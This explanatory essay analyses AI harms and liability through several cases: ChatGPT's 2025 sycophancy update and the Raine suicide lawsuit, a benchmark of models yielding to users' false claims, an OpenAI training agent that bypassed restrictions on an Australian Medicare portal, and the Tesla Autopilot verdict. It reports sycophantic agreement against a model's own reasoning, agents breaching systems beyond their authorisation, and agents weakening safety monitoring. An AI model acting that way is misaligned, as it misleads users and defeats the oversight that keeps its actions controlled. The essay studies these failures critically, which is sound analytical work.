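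Researchers can test for flattery more directly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses personal disputes that people posted online, including some in which other readers judged the writer in the wrong. It scores whether a model validates such a writer anyway, avoids giving direct advice, or accepts the writer's framing.

Removing the thumbs-up signal may not be enough to prevent flattery. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Many companies want their chatbots to be warm, and OpenAI had meant the April update to improve ChatGPT's personality.

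### Which specification the model met

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave. The version in force at the time, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dates from two weeks before the update. Its section "Don't be sycophantic" tells the model to act as a "firm sounding board" for users' ideas and not to hand out praise. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and a warm reply that does not mention the syllables breaks the rule.

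The April model malfunctioned by the standard of the *Model Spec* but worked correctly by the standard of its training reward. A model that followed the *Model Spec* perfectly would not have flattered anyone, while one that earned the highest possible reward would probably have flattered people even more. The reward was therefore flawed under the test for specification-level harm, but the published rule was not.

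As with Mars Polar Lander, a restriction did not carry over from one layer of the specification to the next. OpenAI had a rule against flattery but no release test for it, and the new mix of rewards gave too little weight to whatever had enforced the rule in training.

If only the published rules counted as the specification, a company could reclassify almost any harm as a malfunction by publishing a rule against it. One could still object that a reward is only a means of getting the model to follow those rules, so this was a malfunction. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) took roughly this view when he compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". But the word "bug" suggests that an engineer could find the broken part, and OpenAI's posts describe no error in the training code.

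### The testers who felt something was off

High-reliability theory explains well why OpenAI released the update. The company gave too little weight to a small oddity and to the people who knew the model best. Its hands-on testers were experienced model designers who knew the *Model Spec* thoroughly, and their job was to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good test results, released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

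The testers' warning was easier to recognize in hindsight. They had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Testers may well have had similar misgivings about updates that turned out fine, and a company that acted on every misgiving would release very little.

Still, OpenAI had good reasons to wait. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it could have asked whether the odd tone was a sign of sycophancy. Waiting would also have done little harm, because the previous version was still working. But OpenAI's testers could only give an opinion, whereas sailors on a carrier's deck can stop flight operations themselves. Like the engineers who argued against launching *Challenger*, the testers had to make a case strong enough to outweigh evidence that seemed to favour going ahead.

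OpenAI did better at recovering, since it noticed the problem and began withdrawing the update within three days of completing the release. But better habits alone would not have corrected the reward, so if the testers had stopped this update, the next one might have had the same flaw in a form they did not notice.

### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. This shifts the burden of proof in the testers' favour. The company also said that it would:

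- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- base its use of feedback more on long-term satisfaction
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI added that it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

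It is hard to tell how well these changes worked, because neither of OpenAI's posts about the April update measured how much the model flattered people before or after it. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured a related problem in later models. They had one language model play a user who was mistaken and would not give up, arguing with the model under test for up to 25 turns. Another model judged whether the tested model ended up asserting the user's false claim or stereotype as its own view. The table shows how often this happened in 100 conversations of each kind:

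| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-claim figures include cases, between 2 and 8 percent, in which the model did not give the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have biased its own result, although a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

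In at least half of the failures where Tang and colleagues could read the model's reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct answer. DeepSeek's model, for example, correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by their metal, but after 12 turns it agreed with the user that the lights weigh the cars. In its reasoning, the model had called agreeing a lie and planned to correct the user, but its reply left out the correction. One would expect this if training had rewarded agreement, since the model still had the right answer and gave the user a different one.

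OpenAI's model did best of the four, which is consistent with its new tests having helped. But Tang and colleagues did not test the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, and they measured giving in to pressure, not unprompted praise. Their results do show that a test of only a few turns can make a model look much safer than it is, which matters because some people talk to ChatGPT for months.

### Raine v. OpenAI

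Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Because Adam died two weeks before the April update, the case concerns the design of GPT-4o in general.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines argue that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated their son's most harmful thoughts. They say OpenAI gave it a memory for personal details, a humanlike manner and "heightened sycophancy" to make people depend on it. They also say the company replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to stay in them, which contradicted its instruction not to encourage self-harm. If the Raines are right, this was specification-level harm, and the flaw was in the published rules as well as in the training.

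OpenAI attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT in a court filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The company also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it adds that the original complaint quoted his conversations selectively and the court needs to know about his mental health and circumstances. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", according to PC Gamer.

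OpenAI has a reasonable point about context, because a court cannot decide from a few excerpts how much ChatGPT contributed to the death. Its argument about misuse, in effect that the user rather than the model departed from the specification, is weaker. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it tested how its models answered questions about suicide, so it evidently expected people to ask them. A distressed teenager is also unlikely to be guided by terms of use.

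The Raines' claim that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to flatter people is hard to reconcile with the company's published rule against flattery. They may not need to prove this claim, since a design can be legally defective even if nobody intended the harm.

### The cases as of December 2026

Other families have made similar claims. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits, four of them over suicides, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). A month later the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT had validated the son's paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025).

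In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases, including Raine, to proceed together, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families say it is a product and that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect. The Raines also claim negligence, which can apply to services too.

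Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. A case about what a company told the public depends less on whether its product had a design defect. A published rule that the product did not follow could also count against OpenAI.

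## The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian Medicare portal in 2026

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training got into non-public files behind a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while looking for a figure on medicine spending. As far as anyone has found, it read no patient records, and the direct harm was small. But the Australian government did not hear about it until September, and people still disagree about whether the agent malfunctioned.

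### From the breach to the announcement

OpenAI gives its models research questions during training and testing so that they learn to find and interpret public information. One model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to the company's account, which Gibson (2026) quotes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model was experimental, OpenAI never meant to release it, and it lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products.

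The model had trouble finding the figure. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then bypassed access restrictions on the Medicare portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. This happened on 18 June UTC, early on 19 June in Canberra.

In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI began to review its agents' earlier activity. It found the Medicare breach during that review. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The dates below are in Australian time.

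| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
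| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

Albanese said nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI had also said in its email that it had no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but by the end of September the company said the agent had retrieved some.

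### Whether the agent malfunctioned

OpenAI describes the breach as a malfunction, though it does not use that word. It says its models are "supposed to answer these questions using publicly published statistics" and that this one took actions the company "had not authorised". If keeping to public statistics was part of the specification, the agent departed from it. The Australian government also assumes a malfunction when it refers to "a rogue AI agent".

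The other possibility is that OpenAI told the agent to answer the question, trained it to answer such questions, and did not state the limits. The agent would then have done what OpenAI specified, and the breach would be specification-level harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had accessed government sites in ways they "were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). His statement is compatible with either possibility, because nobody directs an agent to each web page it opens, and the lack of a direction is not a ban.

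Whether training encouraged break-ins depends largely on how OpenAI scored the agent's work. Suppose a correct figure earns 1 point, and an honest report that the figure is not public earns 0. Breaking into a website always yields the figure, but a monitor detects one break-in in ten and deducts 5 points. Breaking in then earns 0.5 points on average (1 minus a tenth of 5), more than the honest report, so training would encourage it. If the monitor detected one break-in in four, the average would fall to −0.25 and training would discourage it. These numbers are invented, but the first case shows how a company can enforce a rule against break-ins and still train a model to break in.

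OpenAI's statements show what its staff expected of the model, but not whether the model had received the rule about public statistics or whether training enforced it. The model's instructions and the scoring method would probably answer that. Without them, the evidence supports saying only that the agent did something OpenAI did not want, not that it malfunctioned.

Even an explicit rule might have been hard to apply. OpenAI's agents also retrieved survey statistics from a reporting system in Victoria, using an access key that somebody had left exposed. OpenAI says it is unclear how accessible this information should have been, because that depends on the Victorian agency's policies. The Medicare portal is a clearer case, since the agent had to get past restrictions to reach the files.

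The plan for the experiment was flawed whether or not the agent malfunctioned, because following it perfectly still left real websites exposed. OpenAI let a partly trained model use the live internet with reduced safeguards, and its monitoring did not alert anyone when the model tried to get into one government site and then got into another. OpenAI's account describes no fault in this arrangement. Developers have to expect some bad behaviour during training, since training exists partly to correct it, just as Uber's engineers had to expect their test car to misclassify some objects.

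CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) says the model "bypassed safeguards during training". If these were OpenAI's own safeguards, part of the experiment may also have failed.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and called staff to review it urgently. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes a security executive, Aviv Nahum, who argues that developers should not rely on an agent to contain itself. Blocking live access is consistent with his advice because it works even if the agent has learned the wrong behavior.

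### OpenAI's other incidents

OpenAI's agents were involved in other incidents besides the Medicare breach. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI published six incidents in September, the first under a new disclosure framework. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but had taken months to find or disclose them. ABC News reported two further cases in October 2026, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

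So many cases in a few months are unlikely to be the result of a one-off fault, and suggest a common cause in how OpenAI trained or supervised its agents. But OpenAI says its review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. If it found most of the cases, the behaviour was very rare, and training cannot have strongly encouraged it. Anthropic revealed similar incidents in July, in which its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organizations. This points to a problem with how the industry builds agents more than to a mistake by one team.

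### Why the news travelled slowly

Rasmussen's levels, which run from the people doing the work up to lawmakers, suit this case well because news of the incident had to pass through nearly all of them. At the lowest level, the agent's instructions led it to look for a figure that was hard to find in public sources. Above that, the researchers ran the experiment without monitoring that would have shown them what the agent was doing.

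OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement. It was unaware of the breach for the first 54, then waited another 29 before telling the government. It later explained that it had wanted to investigate and give a full account. That is a weak excuse, because the portal was still vulnerable on 15 September and somebody with worse intentions could have found the weakness in the meantime. A two-line warning would have been enough to start repairs, and the account OpenAI eventually sent was still wrong about the credentials.

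The way OpenAI sent its warning caused further delay. It wrote to an address meant for the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability", as an outsider who had noticed a flaw might have done. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, which is reasonable for tips from the public. The wait for someone to read the message added less than two days, so checking the inbox more often would have made little difference to the total delay.

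The news then took more than a week to get from Services Australia to the prime minister's office. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government had good procedures for malicious attacks but had not designed them for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new this kind of incident was, so they did not consider early on what it meant for policy. Australia also had no dedicated AI safety law.

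Most of these decisions look ordinary on their own, as Rasmussen would expect, but they were not equally excusable. Staff at Services Australia learned that an AI company had broken into their system only when they read the email, by which time OpenAI had known for four weeks.

A company may also have reasons to keep quiet. Earlier in 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives pressured them not to talk about it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

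### The responsibility gap

OpenAI probably could not have predicted that this model would enter this portal. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can justly be blamed in such cases. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both, because the machine follows rules the maker wrote. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict what it will do. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them and senseless to blame the machine. He did not expect society to give up such machines, so he concluded that nobody would be responsible for some of the harms they cause.

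Several philosophers have replied that developers and users remain responsible. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that learning machines create a responsibility gap only if people choose to use machines they cannot control and agree that nobody will answer for the results. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), points out that such machines seldom act alone. He places most of the responsibility with the people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop or change them.

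Another reply is that Matthias asks for too much foresight. The owner of a dog that bites can be to blame for leaving the gate open even if they cannot predict which visitor it will bite. Similarly, OpenAI needed to foresee only that a partly trained agent with live internet access might go somewhere it should not, rather than the specific breach of the Medicare portal. PM&C's review says that such incidents "were warnings months ago", and OpenAI was able to block live access once it decided to.

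This reply is convincing for the Medicare case if the people who approved the experiment knew of those warnings. OpenAI has apologized as a company, but the public does not know who decided that the agent could use the live internet or who could have stopped it. This is closer to the problem of many hands than to the gap Matthias described. His argument is stronger where a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and the machine still does something nobody expected. Even then, only moral blame would be missing, because a legislature can make the developer liable without it.

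By contrast, responsibility for the 29-day wait is clear. People at OpenAI already knew what had happened, and they alone decided not to tell the government.

### What Australia had done by December 2026

Kwon apologized to the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched its records and found no unauthorized contact with Australian government systems. By then, the government had ordered its departments to review the security of outdated computers.

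On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which are mostly tentative about AI companies. One is that the government "consider" making companies report safety incidents within a fixed time. The recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Albanese also promised a new AI regulator with the power to impose large penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

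Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which summarizes reports by the *Guardian* and Reuters, lists duties that the government may impose, including rapid notification, independent evaluation, and security controls at every stage of development. The security controls matter most here, because rules that applied only once a model was released would not have covered this one.

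Another recommendation is that officials consult the police and other agencies about a "failure to prevent" offence. A company could commit this offence if a model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This would largely close Matthias's gap in law, since a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone foresaw what the model did. The court would also not have to decide whether the model had malfunctioned. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Courts would find it difficult to judge which steps were reasonable, because they would have few established standards for training an agent safely.

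The threat of prosecution may also make companies less willing to report incidents, as pilots were after American aviation authorities stopped protecting those who reported near-collisions. To reduce this risk, the review suggests protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, much as Australia already limits what agencies may do with information about cyberattacks. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

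OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. When a reporter asked Albanese whether the breach would have broken his proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

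## A Tesla Autopilot death and the law on products that worked as designed

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a death, although nobody had shown that any part of the car departed from its design. The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, came under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Courts have long had to decide when a product that works as intended is still defective. The families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT are asking courts to apply the same law to a chatbot.

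### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot combined automatic steering within the lane with cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead, but the driver still had to watch the road. On a two-lane road like this one, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The car kept steering itself, and the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would no longer brake.

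McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

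Tesla stated in its manual that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere. If a driver seemed inattentive, the car gave warnings and eventually locked Autopilot. McGee could unlock it by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Autopilot locked him out 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded the lockouts but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

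### What the two sides argued

Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator and his hands on the wheel, and he admitted he would have stopped if he had been looking. The junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave an attentive driver about 11 seconds at that speed. Tesla had designed its emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions with vehicles in the same lane, not collisions with the side of a vehicle parked beyond a junction. The car detected the Tahoe through a "shadow mode" that gathered data for future features and was not connected to the brakes.

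The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides, replied that Autopilot's design made carelessness like McGee's predictable. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not meant for (a restriction called *geofencing*), monitored drivers better, and made the car warn the driver about obstacles it had detected or brake for them.

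They also blamed Tesla's marketing. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and two days before the crash its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. The marketing is therefore better evidence of what ordinary buyers expected than of what McGee believed.

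The manual excluded Card Sound Road, but the software let McGee use Autopilot there. McGee broke the conditions of use, and the car, as far as anyone could show, did what Tesla had designed it to do. By the test for specification-level harm, the software's design was flawed if blocking Autopilot on that road would have prevented the crash. STAMP explains the case well because the safety constraint existed, but Tesla left the driver to enforce it and did little with feedback showing that McGee often failed to pay attention.

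### The verdict and the appeal

The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant, and Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation:

| | Full compensation | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
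| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total to about $243 million. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so Tesla could not blame them for misusing the car.

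In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

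Even if Tesla loses on liability, it may pay much less. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that only Tesla's share counts, which would reduce the limit to about $128 million. It also cites a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over Autopilot because the system met industry standards.

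### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognize three kinds of product defect. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its specification, like a car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. The other two kinds are flaws in the specification itself. A product has a *design defect* if its intended design is unreasonably dangerous, and a *warning defect* if its maker did not warn users adequately.

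Bloom dismissed the manufacturing claim before the trial because there was no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from what Tesla intended. The plaintiffs had asked her to wait, saying that experts had not yet worked out whether mistakes in developing AI were manufacturing or design defects. She called this argument "specious", and it was weak in this case because the plaintiffs' main complaints were about choices Tesla had made deliberately. But it raises a problem for learned systems, because an error in training can give a model behavior that its developers never chose. Every copy then has the flaw, as with a design defect, but the model also differs from what its developers intended, as with a manufacturing defect.

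Bloom let the warning claim proceed, although McGee had never opened the manual. In Florida, someone who did not read a warning usually cannot sue on the ground that it was inadequate. But the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the electronic manual hard to use, and Bloom thought a jury should decide whether that was why McGee had not read it. She also held that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to pay attention without saying that they could be hurt or killed if they didn't.

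### How a court judges a design

Florida has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can rely on either. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Foreseeable misuse can therefore count against the manufacturer. Marketing also matters under this test, because advertising a car as driving itself raises consumers' expectations.

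Under the *risk-utility test*, the plaintiff has to show that a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Many other states also require plaintiffs to show such an alternative in most design cases.

Suppose that geofencing would prevent ten crashes a year by drivers who trust Autopilot too much, but cause four others by depriving careful drivers of its help on smaller roads. Geofencing would then make the car safer overall. If it prevented four crashes and caused ten, it would make the car more dangerous, even if it would have saved Benavides. These numbers are invented, but Tesla made a similar argument, saying the plaintiffs had never shown that geofencing would improve safety overall.

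Tesla also pointed out that of the more than 70 car models with driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac, used geofencing. Tesla considered the Cadillac's a different kind of system because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. But that one car shows that geofencing was possible. Tesla's own software could evidently distinguish between types of road, because it already applied a lower speed limit away from highways. The plaintiffs' case on emergency braking was weaker because they did not identify any car from 2019 that would have stopped.

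A plaintiff must also show that the defect was a substantial cause of the injury. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Bloom let the jury decide because the plaintiffs had to show only that the design more likely than not contributed to the injury.

Finding an alternative is sometimes easy. For the health-care algorithm, researchers showed that a different prediction target greatly reduced the bias. Finding one is harder when nobody has built a safer version, and an outsider who wants to propose one may need data that only the developer has.

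### When a malfunction is enough

Plaintiffs do not always have to identify the defect. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, describes a Florida lawyer, Robert Hetsler, who was severely burned when his modified Ford Mustang exploded in 2017. Experts never established why the car exploded, but the jury awarded him $103 million, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2026.

The jury could do this because of the *Cassisi inference*, named after a 1981 Florida case about a clothes dryer. If a product malfunctions in normal use and injures someone, jurors may infer that it was defective when it was sold. The reasoning is that a car doesn't explode unless something is wrong with it, and that it would be unfair to deny compensation just because the fire destroyed the evidence. Other states have similar rules.

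The inference is little help to someone harmed by a product that worked as specified. It depends on a difference between what the product did and what it should have done. That difference is obvious when a car explodes, but in *Benavides* the parties disputed what Autopilot should have done. A car that keeps going while its driver presses the accelerator is not obviously malfunctioning. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings said the car had malfunctioned because it detected the obstacles and did not react. But Tesla could answer that it had never designed the car to react to them. The plaintiffs then had to challenge the design, which in Florida requires expert witnesses.

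The inference could work for an AI system whose maker had made a specific promise about it, for example if an agent deleted files after its maker said it could only read them. It would not have helped the patients whom the health-care algorithm passed over, because the algorithm predicted costs accurately.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems that people use online, so European courts should not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

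A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and whether it can go on learning after its release. They do not divide defects into three kinds, and the injured person does not have to propose an alternative design. That person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

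| A court presumes a defect if | Help when the product worked as designed |
|---|---|
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | Little |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage | Only if such a rule exists |
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as the court required | Considerable, if records would show how the company chose its design |
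| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect is likely | Some, especially for learned systems |

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes, so this presumption has much the same limits as the Cassisi inference. The presumption for excessive difficulty is more useful. The directive mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Cummings faced a problem of this kind, because she could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. But this presumption requires evidence that a defect is likely, and it cannot settle a disagreement about values. Everyone understood how Autopilot could be switched on at Card Sound Road, but they disagreed about whether Tesla should have allowed it.

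The definition of a defect helps most with that disagreement. An injured person could argue that the public is entitled to expect a car company to enforce its own limits on where a system may operate. But companies can rebut any of the presumptions.

In Europe, a company is also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This *state-of-the-art defence* is narrower than the Florida rule with a similar name, under which jurors consider the technical knowledge and other circumstances at the time of manufacture. Tesla used the Florida rule to argue that its car matched or surpassed its competitors. That argument would not be enough in Europe, because a whole industry can share a defect that somebody could have discovered. Tesla's manual already warned against using automatic steering on such roads, and the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that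 carmakers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for.

The European defence protects companies in what Downer calls an epistemic accident, where a reasonable belief turns out to be false. The injured person then bears the loss, unless national law removes the defence, which the directive allows within limits. For software, the company may have to keep up with new knowledge as long as it controls the product through updates.

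The two systems would also divide the damages differently. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party, such as McGee, contributed to the harm. If a European court held Tesla liable for the same losses, Tesla would owe all $129 million and could try to recover part of it from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so investors who lost money in the flash crash would get nothing under it.

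### Why courts divide fault and theorists do not

The percentages in *Benavides* are judgements about responsibility, which the jury needed to divide the damages. They can't measure how much of the crash each party caused. If McGee had looked up, he would have stopped. If the plaintiffs were right, he would also have been more attentive had Autopilot been unavailable. Either change would have prevented the whole crash, so causation can't be split into shares of 67 and 33 percent.

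An AcciMap would have included people who were not on the verdict form. Industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use systems like Autopilot. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, had not required carmakers to adopt the NTSB's recommendation. Somebody had also designed the dark road, which ended at a junction where other drivers had failed to stop. None of these people had to pay, and a lawyer had little reason to investigate them. Rasmussen's warning about stop rules applies to lawsuits too, because they tend to stop at someone who can be held liable and can afford to pay.

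Yet this lawsuit covered more of the causes than many accident investigations do. Tesla wanted the jury to blame only the driver, as prosecutors had after the Tempe crash, but the jury also blamed Tesla. The plaintiffs also hired a data expert who showed that Tesla had crash data it had repeatedly denied having, according to Michigan Public (2025). Electrek reports that the judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over this. A lawsuit can therefore reveal causes that a company would prefer to hide, though the prospect of paying damages is also a reason to hide them.

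### Compensation without blame

Angulo waited more than six years for a verdict and then faced an appeal. One way to avoid such disputes is *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts already call product liability strict, but the name is misleading in design cases, where courts applying the risk-utility test come close to asking whether the company made a reasonable choice. A stricter rule would make the company pay whenever its system caused an injury, even if no one could show a defect.

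*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, modelled on old rules about animals. It would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A chatbot that gives poor advice is like a small dog, and a system that drives a car is like a pit bull, whose owner faces tighter rules and can be liable for harm. Dangerous systems without an owner are like wolves, and liability does not help with them because there is no owner to pay for the harm.

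In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that companies should be responsible for their AI agents as they are for their employees. Otherwise, they would have an incentive to replace people with software to escape responsibility. Under this rule, a company would not be liable for every harm, but it could not use the software's unpredictability as an excuse.

*No-fault compensation* goes further by paying injured people from a fund, without a lawsuit. New Zealand has done this for accidental injuries since 1974, funded by levies and taxes, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation. Such a fund could have paid Angulo without anyone having to decide whether Autopilot was defective or how much of the fault was McGee's. It would suit epistemic accidents and the gap that Matthias described, because injured people can need treatment even when no one is to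 blame.

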